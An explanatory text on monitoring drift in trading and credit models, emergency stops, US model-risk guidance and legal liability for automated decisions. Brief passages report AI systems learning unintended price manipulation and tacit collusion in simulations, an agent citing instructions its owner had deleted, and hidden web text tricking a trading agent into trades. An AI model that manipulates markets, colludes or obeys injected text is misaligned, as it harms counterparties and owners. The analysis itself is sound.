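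The first type of AI was Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each learner keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. The second was DeepSeek's R1, a language model that received the rules in a prompt and reasoned about them. Each investor had a separate copy of the model.

The Q-learners and the language-model investors both chose correctly at the extremes of θ. Between the extremes, the Q-learners all switched from withdrawing to staying at about θ = 0.56. The language-model investors split, even though they had identical prompts. Some expected the others to stay, while the rest expected a run or made no prediction. Such a split makes the outcome harder to predict, although a partial withdrawal can do less damage than a full one.

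The researchers then added default risk. Staying now paid the full amount (with 2 in place of 2θ) with probability θ and nothing otherwise, so its average value was unchanged. The language-model investors behaved as before. The Q-learners mostly withdrew, even where staying was the better choice whatever the others did. At θ = 0.8, for example, staying was worth 1.05 on average even if all 29 others left.

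The cause is the way they learn. After each result, a Q-learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards what it received:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × payoff

Staying at θ = 0.8 is worth 1.6 if everyone stays. Five defaults in a row reduce an estimate of 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1, so the learner withdraws. After that it can find out what staying would have paid only by experimenting, which it does less as training goes on, so the mistake persists. A lender that refuses a whole group of applicants has the same problem. Slower learning delayed the mass withdrawals and smaller default losses reduced them, but neither is likely to prevent them over a long enough run.

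Information changed the language models' behaviour more than risk did. When each investor received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ, each withdrew if its reading was below a threshold, and their withdrawals closely matched the theory. They also withdrew less often when the prompt described the game without mentioning money or funds.

The experiments cover only one language model, which made each decision once and never learned from earlier results. The fund has no market price, the two types of AI never play together, and nobody steps in to stop a run. The Q-learners are also much simpler than the systems trading firms use.

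The language-model results may look inconsistent with DX Terminal Pro, where copies of one model rushed into the same token. One plausible reason is that those agents saw a ranked list and current prices that pointed to the same few tokens, whereas investors in the fund game had nothing to indicate what the others would do. If so, a supervisor assessing whether agents will crowd together should check what information they are shown as well as which model they use.

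## Watching a system in use and responding to a shift

The owner of a live system needs planned responses to changes in conditions, and measures that show when those changes have happened. Many of these measures have to be indirect, because defaults and evidence of a lost trading edge take a long time to appear.

### What to measure and how often

Daily checks are mainly for faults and breached limits, and monthly checks are for drift. Once a year, the owner should retest each assumption on the list.

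| | Trading system | Lending system |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Failed or repeated orders, positions against limits, actual trading costs against the forecast, losses beyond VaR | Number of applications, missing or impossible values, approval rate |
| Monthly | Exposure to the market, overlap with other strategies, returns on calm and stressed days | Stability of inputs and scores, share of loans 30 days late by age of loan and month of lending |
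| Yearly | Break-even trading cost, break-even share of stressed months, comparison with an index fund | Defaults against predictions by risk group and year of lending, comparison with the challenger |

Both kinds of system also need a daily comparison of the code and settings in use with the versions that somebody approved.

Each measure needs a threshold and a named person who must act when the measure crosses it. The owner can choose the threshold by running the measure on past data and counting how often it would have raised an alarm in quiet years and before known trouble.

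### The population stability index

Credit teams commonly use the population stability index (PSI) to compare the cases a model sees now with the cases used to build it. An analyst sorts both groups into the same bands and calculates

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the share of the original cases in band i and aᵢ is the share of the new ones. Here is a small example for a lender's credit scores:

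| Credit score band | Share when the model was built | Share this month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 15% | 0.051 |
| Second | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Highest | 25% | 35% | 0.034 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.105 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 counts as stable, one above 0.25 counts as a large change, and values in between need a closer look. These cut-offs ignore sample size. If a lender uses ten bands and gets only 100 applications a month, its PSI would exceed 0.1 in about a third of months by chance alone. With 10,000 applications, chance adds about 0.001 to the PSI.

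An alarm on inputs can also go off when nothing is wrong. In the example, the applicants have become safer, perhaps because of an advertising campaign, and the model may still score them well. PSI doesn't measure the direction of a shift, so its value would be the same if the shares were reversed and the applicants had become riskier.

The opposite failure, in which PSI misses a harmful change, is more expensive. In the earlier example of a lender whose defaults rose from 500 to 800, the mix of borrowers did not change, so the PSI for the second year is zero, although the lender lost an extra $2.1 million. PSI can only detect shifts in inputs, so it needs to be used with a measure based on outcomes.

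### A cumulative-sum alarm on errors

A cumulative-sum alarm adds up small errors in the same direction and goes off when the total is too large to attribute to chance. The statistician E. S. Page proposed the method in 1954 for checking the quality of factory output.

Suppose 2,000 loans reach the end of their third month each week, and the model predicts that 60 of them will have been 30 days late at least once. In past years the weekly count had a standard deviation of 10. The lender keeps a running total:

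total(t) = max(0, total(t−1) + late loans(t) − 60 − 5)

Suppose a model predicts 60 late loans a week. A monitor can keep a running total, adding each week's late loans minus 65, which is the prediction plus an allowance of 5 for ordinary variation. An alarm goes off when the total passes 50. If eight weeks bring 72, 65, 74, 70, 68, 77, 71 and 75 late loans, the total goes 7, 7, 16, 21, 24, 36, 42, 52, and the alarm goes off in the eighth week. A simpler rule that waits for one week above 90, three standard deviations over the prediction, would not have raised an alarm.

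If the true average rises from 60 to 70, the cumulative sum takes about 10 weeks on average to detect it, compared with 44 weeks for the simpler rule. Both give a false alarm less than once in ten years. The cumulative sum takes about 38 weeks to detect a rise half as large. These figures assume that weekly counts are independent and normally distributed. Late payments tend to come in runs, so a real lender would get more false alarms and should set the alarm level by simulation on its own history.

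The same method works badly on trading returns. If a strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1 loses its whole edge overnight, it takes about six years of returns, on average, before the evidence favours "no edge" over "the old edge" by 20 to 1. A trader therefore has to watch things that can be measured faster, such as trading costs, volatility, and whether the signal still predicts anything across hundreds of stocks.

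### How late credit outcomes delay detection

*PDx* (Amed, Chan and Banerjee, 2025) describes the year's wait for complete defaults as a problem for building models, but the wait also delays detection of a shift. Suppose applicants become riskier in January 2027. A lender that waits for complete defaults gets its first evidence in January 2028, from only one month of lending. If it uses the three-month measure above, the first loans reach that point around the start of April and the alarm goes off, on average, in the middle of June. By then the lender has made more than five months of risky loans, less than half as many as if it had waited for complete defaults. An early measure is useful only while it predicts later losses, and early measures became less predictive in the pandemic, when relief schemes hid missed payments.

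The lender can often do better by looking at old loans too. If a recession is the cause, loans of every age go bad in the same months, and late payments rise across the whole portfolio within weeks. If the cause is a new broker sending weaker applicants, they rise only among the new loans. Splitting late payments by calendar month and by month of lending therefore lets the lender tell early whether something has changed and what it is.

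Amed and colleagues' system builds new models every month, without waiting for an alarm, and keeps whichever model, old or new, does best on loans from a later period. In their tests on peer-to-peer, business and car loans, tree-based models ranked borrowers best but needed frequent updates, while logistic regression and neural networks lost more accuracy over time. When outcomes take 12 months to observe, though, each rebuild adds only one more month of year-old loans, so monthly rebuilding makes most sense for small, short loans, whose outcomes are known sooner.

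### Responses, from mild to drastic

The mildest response is to recalibrate, for example by shifting the log-odds as described earlier. This takes little work and is easy to undo, but it can't improve the ranking of borrowers.

Retraining fits the model again on newer data and can restore the ranking. It requires enough outcomes from the new conditions, and it in effect produces a new model that makes new mistakes and needs to be tested again.

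A manual adjustment, which banks call an overlay, is useful when people know something that is not yet in the data. If a government closes restaurants, a lender can raise the predicted default rate for restaurant workers that week. No statistical method could do so until those workers missed payments. But overlays rest on judgement and tend to stay in place after the reason for them has passed. Whoever adds one should record its size and purpose, set an expiry date, and later compare the outcomes with the model's original predictions.

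Cutting limits means smaller loans, fewer approvals or smaller positions. It doesn't repair anything, but it works when nobody yet knows what is wrong.

The owner doesn't have to go through these responses in order. Acting makes sense when

p × loss avoided > (1 − p) × profit given up

where p is the chance that the model has really failed. Suppose halving a portfolio's new lending would save $400,000 a month if the model is broken and cost $100,000 a month in lost profit if it is fine. The cut is worth making once p passes 20%, long before the evidence would justify a new model. A cut that the lender can easily reverse should come early.

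The last resort is to switch the system off. Traders often tie this to a loss limit, which will sometimes stop a good strategy. If returns are independent and normally distributed, with yearly average μ and volatility σ, the chance that a strategy ever falls a fraction D below its starting value is

e^(−2μD/σ²)

A strategy with an average annual return of 10% and a volatility of 10% has a 13.5% chance of ever falling 10% below its starting value, so a loss limit at that level would eventually close about one such strategy in seven. A worthless strategy with the same volatility has a 50% chance of reaching the limit within 2.2 years. A 20% limit would close fewer than one good strategy in fifty, but a worthless one would take almost nine years to have a 50% chance of reaching it.

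A firm that switches a system off also needs a fallback. A lender can go back to an older scorecard or to loan officers. A trading firm has to decide in advance whether the stop cancels outstanding orders and whether it keeps or sells existing positions, because selling everything in a falling market may cost more than the fault.

### A comparison of updating policies on loan data

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compared four ways of maintaining a loan-default model, using about 1.35 million loans from LendingClub, the online lender in the audit described earlier. The model, a boosted-tree model trained on loans made before 2010, scored each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. The first policy left the model unchanged, the second recalibrated it every year on the previous year's outcomes, and the third retrained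 it every year on the latest three years of data. The fourth acted only when a drift measure, similar in purpose to PSI, passed a threshold.

Under this triggered policy, small drift leads to no action, and moderate drift leads to recalibration if the probabilities have become inaccurate. Large drift always leads to retraining, and also to recalibration if accuracy has fallen. Recalibration costs 1 unit and retraining costs 5. Instability is the average yearly change in AUC plus the average yearly change in calibration error, which is the typical gap between predicted and actual default rates.

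| Policy | Cost | Average AUC | Average calibration error (percentage points) | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 0.608 | 3.5 | 0.032 |
| Recalibrate every year | 9 | 0.608 | 2.6 | 0.042 |
| Retrain every year | 45 | 0.661 | 2.5 | 0.031 |
| Triggered, with two recalibrations | 12 | 0.641 | 3.2 | 0.029 |
| Triggered, with one recalibration | 11 | 0.641 | 2.6 | 0.035 |

Rahman and Tabassum favour the triggered policy with two recalibrations, which was the most stable and cost 73% less than yearly retraining. It retrained only once in nine years. That single retraining captured about 60% of the improvement in ranking that nine retrainings gave. (The cost of 12 probably includes the initial training, since one retraining and two recalibrations come to 7.)

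The evidence for the stability gain is weak. Rahman and Tabassum chose the thresholds with hindsight, by trying 69 settings on the same nine years they used for the comparison. The 95% intervals for instability overlap heavily, at 0.026 to 0.069 for the triggered policy and 0.028 to 0.066 for yearly retraining. The intervals are also doubtful, because the method draws years at random and so compares years that were not adjacent. The figure for the model without updates, 0.032, falls outside its interval of 0.033 to 0.078. The study also assumes that each year's outcomes are known as soon as the year ends, which no lender can count on.

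Stability may also be the wrong target, because the measure counts improvements as instability. Adding the second recalibration made the triggered policy smoother but raised its average calibration error from 2.6 points to 3.2, nearly as high as with no updates. A lender that cares about losses should probably prefer the version with one recalibration. The drift rule has another gap. It checks inputs first, so it does nothing if the applicants stay the same but their default rate doubles.

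The more dependable finding is that yearly recalibration brought calibration almost to the level of yearly retraining, at a fifth of the cost, but did not improve the ranking. The cost units are not dollars, and whether better ranking is worth 45 of them depends on the size of the loan book. A large lender could recover the cost of many rebuilds from a small fall in defaults.

### Reacting too strongly

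Recalibrating the model every year made it less steady than leaving it alone. Rahman and Tabassum attribute this to a flexible correction that follows short-lived noise. A simple correction can also make a lender's model less steady if it is fitted to conditions that do not last.

Suppose a model's default predictions are off by x(t) in year t, and the lender fully corrects for last year's error. The remaining error is x(t) − x(t−1). If the errors average zero and have variance σ², and r is the correlation between one year's error and the next, the variance after correction is

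2σ²(1 − r)

This is smaller than σ² only if r is above 0.5. With r at 0.4, a full correction makes the variance 20% larger than it would be with no correction, while correcting by only 40% of last year's error makes it 16% smaller. In general, the best share to correct is r. A lender rarely knows r well, which is a reason to correct part of the way and then check the error again. When a change is plainly permanent, such as a new law, r is close to 1 and the full correction is right.

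Retraining on crisis data is a larger version of the same mistake. Suppose a lender retrains on the latest 36 months, made up of 12 crisis months with a 12% default rate and 24 calm months with a 4% rate. The model learns an average default rate of 6.7%, but if crises take up 10% of months in the long run, the average should be 4.8%. The lender would refuse good borrowers or charge them too much, and it might not find out, because refused applicants produce no repayment records. A model can also over-react without retraining, as the lending platform Upstart's did in 2025 when it responded too strongly to economic signals.

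Throwing the crisis data away is no better. The three-year window eventually does this too, because once the crisis is more than three years old, the model is trained on no crisis data. A better option is to keep the crisis loans but give them less weight. In this example, a weight of 0.22 for each crisis loan, against 1 for each calm one, reduces the crisis share to 10%, though choosing that share still requires a guess about how common crises will be. The lender can also keep the old model running as a challenger and require the new one to perform acceptably on both calm and stressed years before it makes any decisions.

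### Change control and emergency stops at Knight Capital and Two Sigma

Some of the largest losses come from changes a firm makes to its own system. Knight Capital, then one of the biggest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. An October 2013 order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes what happened.

Knight had prepared new code for its order router, which ran on eight servers. A technician failed to copy the code to one of them, and nobody checked. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When the market opened, the eighth server ran the old function, which kept sending orders even after customers' orders had been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, the router made over four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with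 about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and short positions worth another $3.15 billion.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not linked to any control that could stop orders. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old function there too.

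Knight lost an average of $10 million a minute, so an automatic stop at the $2 million limit would have helped more than any skilled diagnosis. When a fault causes losses that quickly, the firm has to stop the orders before looking for the cause. Knight needed a $400 million rescue from investors within days. The SEC's $12 million penalty was small compared with the trading loss.

The SEC (2025) found that employees at Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that trades with computer models, had recognised weaknesses in some of the firm's models by March 2019, but that the firm did not address them until August 2023. According to the SEC's order, many employees could edit the database that stored model settings. One employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led the firm to make investments for clients that it would not otherwise have made. Two Sigma repaid $165 million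 to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings.

A daily comparison of live code and settings with the approved versions could have caught both the missing code at Knight and the altered settings at Two Sigma. The firms would also have needed to make someone responsible for acting on the results. Two Sigma's staff had already found the weakness, and the charge was that the firm did too little about it for more than four years. Monitoring reports that nobody acts on can become evidence against the firm.

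### The American guidance of April 2026

For banks, the main American document on these duties is SR 26-2, the model risk guidance that the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued on 17 April 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, which had applied since 2011, and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. In a bulletin issued the same day, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

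SR 26-2 calls for banks to judge whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. It lists overlays, adjustment and redevelopment as possible responses. How often to check depends on the model, how quickly new data arrive, and how much the bank relies on the model. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before anyone has validated it, as long as it tells users about the limitations and adds controls such as limits on use. In a crisis, for example, a lender may want a retrained model within weeks.

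SR 26-2 covers the risk that one model depends on another, as well as the shared assumptions discussed earlier. When an alarm goes off on one model, the bank should check every other model that uses that model's output or the same inputs. To do that, it needs an up-to-date list of its models and what each one uses.

The revised guidance gives banks more freedom and less detailed instruction. The law firm Orrick's comparison, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), notes that the new text drops the detailed discussion of VaR backtesting, early-warning measures and the analysis of manual overrides. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion. As explained earlier, supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. A careful bank loses little, since it would have kept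 its own thresholds anyway, but a bank that ran these checks mainly because examiners asked for them now has less reason to continue.

SR 26-2 does not cover generative or agentic AI. The agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), a list that runs to 13 November, does not include one. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the third agency, did publish a request, but it concerns examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

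By June, US bank examiners were asking banks whether they had "kill switches" for AI, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October, they were asking how banks could shut down autonomous systems and keep agents from exceeding their authority, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

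On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which it calls by the administration's term, "Super Intelligence". Under the framework, the strength of controls depends on the consequences of a failure and how much the system can do on its own. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may therefore need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) lists kill switches for misbehaving agents among its themes.

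According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new requirements, but it indicates that examiners may check whether a bank monitors rare, harmful events as well as average performance, and whether it has tested how to suspend a system and carry on without it. In this framework, human oversight of a running system means active monitoring by people with the authority and practical ability to intervene. Knight had people watching its positions in 2012, but their monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts and the firm had no procedure for stopping the router.

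## Working out who bears the loss when a decision goes wrong

When an automated system makes a bad decision, the loss stays with whoever holds the position or the loan unless a law or a contract moves it to somebody else. Whether the loss moves usually depends on who suffered the harm, what duty the firm owed that person, what the person has to prove, and whether a contract shifted the risk in advance.

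| Who suffered | Main duty | What they have to show | What a contract can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client of an investment adviser | To act with care and disclose important facts | That the adviser fell short and that this caused the loss | The mandate and the fees, but not the adviser's duties under American statute |
| The other side of a trade | To honour the trade | To undo it, a mistake that the other side knew about | Exchange rules may allow cancellation |
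| Retail customer using an AI agent | The broker must carry out orders properly | That the broker's own system failed | A great deal, because terms put the agent's choices on the customer |
| Borrower or refused applicant | To explain refusals and not to discriminate | A breach and, for damages, usually some harm | Very little |
| Other traders in the market | Not to manipulate prices | Often intent, which regulators usually have to prove | Nothing |

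### A forecast that was honest and wrong

A change in market regime alone seldom makes a firm liable. Courts and regulators generally judge a forecast by what the firm knew and did when it made it, and don't treat a loss as proof of carelessness.

Two firms each run $100 million on the earlier strategy, which breaks even when 20% of months are stressed. The stressed share rises to 30%, and both funds lose an average of $500,000 a month. The first firm had tested the strategy in each regime, told clients about the 20% figure and cut its positions when the stressed share passed it. Its clients probably have no claim. The second firm never ran that test but told clients the strategy suited all market conditions. Its clients may well have a claim, although they still have to show that the false statement made a difference, for example because they would otherwise have invested less.

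A firm can also start out honest and become liable later, if it learns that a model is failing and does nothing. Two Sigma, for example, left known weaknesses alone for more than four years. The assumption list, the test results and the record of alarms are therefore evidence for or against a firm, depending on whether it acted on them.

### Investment clients and AXA Rosenberg's hidden error

In the United States, an investment adviser has a fiduciary duty to act in its clients' best interests and tell them all the important facts. The SEC can enforce this duty by proving negligence, without showing intent to deceive. Clients have a harder time suing, because the Supreme Court decided in 1979 that they can't seek damages under the Investment Advisers Act itself. They usually rely instead on state law, their contract or the rules against securities fraud.

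AXA Rosenberg, a Californian money manager, chose shares with a model that ran largely without human involvement. One component measured risk, and another, the optimiser, weighed it against expected return. In April 2007 the firm connected a new risk component to the optimiser. Some of the new component's figures were decimals and others percentages, and the code failed to convert them, so the optimiser gave too little weight to risks that many shares have in common, such as belonging to the same industry. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), the firm's simulations did not reveal the error, and nobody independent had checked the programmers' work.

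An employee found the error in June 2009 and wanted to fix it immediately. A senior official told staff to keep quiet and leave it until the next version of the model. Clients were already complaining that their portfolios held too much in certain industries, and in July the firm told one of them that market volatility was to blame. Staff corrected the code between September and November, and the chief executive learned of the error late in November. The firm told the SEC about the error on 31 March 2010, after the SEC had announced an inspection, and told clients two weeks later.

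Volatility was a believable excuse because the error ran through the 2008 crisis, when a correct model would also have lost money. To separate the two causes for the settlement, an outside firm estimated, for each month and portfolio, how much extra exposure the error could have created and what that exposure earned or lost. For example, if the error led a $100 million portfolio to hold five percentage points too much in bank shares, and those shares did 10 points worse than the rest of the portfolio that month, the error cost $500,000 and the client bears the rest of any loss. The total across 608 of the manager's 1,421 portfolios was $216.8 million, an average of about $357,000 each.

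AXA Rosenberg repaid that sum and paid a $25 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. The firm paid $65 million to settle a separate client lawsuit led by four pension funds, according to Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011). Its assets fell from about $70 billion at the end of 2009 to $29 billion in June 2011, partly because clients left over the error. The SEC (2011) also charged the co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, with fraud for concealing the error. He paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry, according to Courthouse News' *SEC Whacks Quant*.

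The SEC's main charge was concealment, but it also found that the research unit lacked adequate procedures for testing and changing code, which is a violation even if nobody hides anything. The group had a written policy that any control failure causing a loss of $25,000 must be reported to its most senior managers. The loss was more than 8,000 times that amount, but the people who knew about the error ignored the policy.

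### Transamerica's untested models

A firm can be liable for an error even if nobody hid it. The SEC's *In the Matter of AEGON USA Investment Management, LLC* (2018) concerns four Transamerica companies that sold 15 funds and portfolios between 2011 and 2015 as being run by a proprietary quantitative model. The group assigned one analyst, with a recent MBA and no experience managing portfolios, to build the models.

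An internal audit in autumn 2011 found no formal controls to ensure that the models worked. Managers estimated that they could fix this by March 2012. Meanwhile they launched a new income fund, although a risk employee had warned in an email that they were putting "the cart before the horse". Within three days of the launch, a quick review found that the fund's allocations did not add up to 100%. Full validation began only in summer 2013 and eventually found more than 50 errors, including 1.77 where the analyst had meant 1.77%. In September 2013 the investment manager stopped using the income fund's model without telling investors.

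The SEC reasoned that advertising a fund as model-driven necessarily implied that the model worked as intended. The firms had launched the funds without confirming this, so the claim was misleading from the first day, before anyone knew of a particular error. The sister company that sold the strategies to its own clients was also liable. Its employees had discussed the danger in emails ("we take the hit if he screws it up") but had not told clients about it. A firm that sells another firm's model therefore needs its own reason to believe the model works.

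The Transamerica group paid $97.6 million, all of it for investors. This included $53.3 million in disgorgement (money earned through the violations), $8 million in interest and a $36.3 million penalty, according to the SEC's *Transamerica Entities to Pay $97 Million to Investors* (2018). Two executives paid $65,000 and $25,000. AXA Rosenberg, by contrast, repaid its clients' estimated losses. A firm whose untested model happens to do well can still face a penalty, although its clients would have little to claim.

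Some of the portfolios in the case had a control that cut their holdings of shares when markets became volatile. The prospectuses called it a guideline, although in some markets it determined how much the portfolios held in shares. Before a change to the control in 2012, the manager predicted that a portfolio with a 75% target for shares would hold an average of about 59%. The control may have protected investors in falling markets, but it reduced their returns in rising ones, which they had not been told to expect. A builder who adds a volatility limit to an existing fund also has to change the fund's description.

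### Tyndaris v VWM: what the investor was promised

An English court came close to ruling on an AI-run investment account. In December 2017, the London fund manager Tyndaris began trading for the Hong Kong investor Samathur Li Kin-kan, using a system it described as artificial intelligence. By February, Li had committed $2.5 billion. The account lost $20.5 million on 14 February 2018, and Li withdrew. According to Bloomberg's *‘Captain Magic’ Clashes With Tycoon Over $5 Billion Hedge Fund*, Tyndaris sued Li's company, VWM, for $3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM claimed $23 million, alleging that Tyndaris had overpromised.

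The loss was about 0.8% of the committed money and came when a sudden rise in volatility had hit many funds. One bad day on that scale is almost no evidence of whether a system works, so the case depended on what Tyndaris had said about the system. Collyer Bristow, a law firm, lists questions that the court was due to decide, including how the system operated, what tests Tyndaris had run before advertising it and how much human intervention was appropriate. Whether the system was fit for its purpose was also an issue, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019).

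The question of testing could have decided the case. Under England's Misrepresentation Act 1967, a party whose false statement induced a contract owes damages unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. A manager with no record of tests would struggle to prove this. The parties settled in May 2020, so there is no judgment, and the case shows at most what lawyers will ask for.

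### Counterparties: whose knowledge counts when programs trade

When a program makes an absurd trade, its owner will want to cancel it. The leading case on this is the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did most of the market-making on it with its own program. In April 2017 its staff changed some passwords and forgot to update the program. The program lost access to outside prices, and the exchange's list of offers emptied. Quoine's software then flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

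The best price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its program needed a price even when the market was empty, so its designer, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the two customers had been mistaken about the price. A contract can fail because of one side's mistake if the other side knew about it, but no human on either side knew that these trades were happening. The majority held that, for deterministic programs, what matters is what the programmer knew from the time of programming until the contract formed. It asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he set the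 price to take advantage of that.

The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to protect B2C2 from unexpected events, and the appeal judges agreed that there was no sinister motive. They also thought the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was irreversible, so Quoine was liable for breach of contract and had to bear the consequences of forgetting an update.

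Jonathan Mance, a former British Supreme Court judge, dissented. Boonen's first message the next morning was headed "Major Quoine database breakdown", so B2C2 recognised the error as soon as a person looked. Mance, who described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", would have asked what a trader would have thought on seeing the actual trades. He would have allowed the reversal because no third party had yet relied on the trades.

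The majority's rule gives traders more certainty, since they don't have to wonder whether a review the next day will cancel a surprising trade, but Mance's rule gives the fairer result on these facts. In 2024 the United Nations commission on trade law adopted a model law on automated contracting with a provision closer to Mance's view. Under that provision, a party may not rely on an action by the other side's system if the other side could not reasonably have expected the action and the first party knew or should have known that. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

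Learned models fit the majority's test poorly. The court defined a deterministic program as one that always gives the same output for the same input and cannot develop responses of its own. A neural network with fixed weights meets the first half of this definition, but no programmer chose the prices it quotes. A language-model agent usually fails even the first half because it picks its words partly at random. For such systems, a court would probably examine more closely what their operators learned later. If a firm learns from monitoring that its agent is profiting from a counterparty's broken price feed and lets it continue, that knowledge already counts under the majority's test.

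A clear rule agreed in advance is the cheapest protection. Quoine posted a notice that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts found that the notice was not part of the contract. American stock exchanges have rules for clearly erroneous trades, and they cancelled the most extreme trades of the 2010 flash crash.

### Retail customers and their agents

Finder's review found that brokers' terms put the risk of an AI agent's bad trades on the customer. This is because the customer chooses the agent, connects it to the account and authorises it to trade, so the broker treats its orders as the customer's own. American rules require a broker to act in a customer's best interest when it recommends an investment, but an order from the customer's own agent isn't a recommendation by the broker.

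The terms matter less when the broker's own systems fail. The probable results in some common situations are:

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The agent bought a share that fell | The customer |
| The agent misread an instruction and bought 1,000 shares instead of 100 | The customer, with a possible claim against the agent's maker if its terms allow one |
| The broker's software filled one order twice | The broker, perhaps up to a limit in its terms |
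| The broker's software ignored a spending limit that it had offered to enforce | The broker, on the same condition |
| Hidden text on a web page tricked the agent into trading | Unsettled, but the order came with valid authority, so probably the customer |

Some laws limit what contract terms can do. Britain's conduct rules forbid investment firms from excluding liability for breaking their regulatory duties, and courts in the European Union can refuse to apply unfair terms in consumer contracts. Neither rule would make a broker cover losses caused by a bad forecast.

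Small sums are a bigger obstacle to recovering losses than the wording of the terms. Robinhood's figures imply that the average customer with an agent account held at most about $1,700 in it. A customer who lost half of that would spend more on a lawyer than the claim was worth. American brokers also usually require customers to take disputes to private arbitration, which produces few public rulings on what the terms mean.

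### Market abuse when nobody intended it

A trading system can also harm strangers by distorting prices. Many of the offences that cover this depend on intent. American law, for example, defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts it. Spoofers do this to mislead other traders about demand or supply.

Criminal prosecution works when a person designed the scheme. In 2015 a jury convicted Michael Coscia, a futures trader, of spoofing with a program, and the programmer who wrote it testified about what Coscia had asked for. Prosecution works less well against people who supply a trader's software. Prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written software for Navinder Sarao, the London trader in the flash crash case. In 2019 the judge threw out one charge, the jury could not agree on the others, and the prosecutors dropped the case.

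A system that learns by trial and error may engage in misconduct that nobody intended. Suppose a firm rewards a trading system only for profit, and the system learns to move prices in its favour by posting large orders and then cancelling them. Its owner never asked for this and may not recognise the pattern. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated traders that learned in a similar way. The simulated traders learned to hold back their trading and share higher profits, as a cartel would, although they had no agreement and could not communicate.

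One reply is to look at what the people around the system knew, as the Singapore court did. A firm that sees the cancelled orders and the profits in its daily report, and leaves the system running, has something close to intent. American commodities rules also cover reckless deception, which doesn't require intent. But this approach fails if the firm didn't notice, and it gives firms a reason not to look.

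Another option is to drop the requirement to prove intent. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation already treats an order as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false signal about supply, demand or price, unless the trader had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted practice. Regulators can impose fines on this basis, while EU countries reserve criminal penalties for intentional cases. But honest market makers also cancel most of their orders as prices change, so a test based on effects can catch ordinary trading.

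Yavar Bathaee's *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) proposes that courts apply the intent test on a sliding scale, keeping the usual test where people supervise a system or can see how it reaches decisions, and relaxing it where the system runs alone or nobody can explain its decisions.

The most practical response is probably to penalize firms for poor controls, which requires no proof of intent. The SEC penalized Knight Capital under a rule that requires brokers to have controls to stop erroneous orders, and American commodities firms must supervise their trading. Regulators can then examine whether a firm tested for manipulative patterns and could stop the system. Such cases are easier to prove, but the penalty may be far smaller than the profit from manipulation.

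A language-model agent's written reasons are weak evidence of its intent. One agent in Barton and colleagues' fleet kept citing instructions that its owner had deleted weeks earlier.

### Borrowers in the European Union

A borrower harmed by a credit model has usually been refused a loan or charged too much for one. EU law mainly gives these borrowers rights over how the lender decides, and entitles them to compensation only in some cases.

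Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A firm may make them only if the contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

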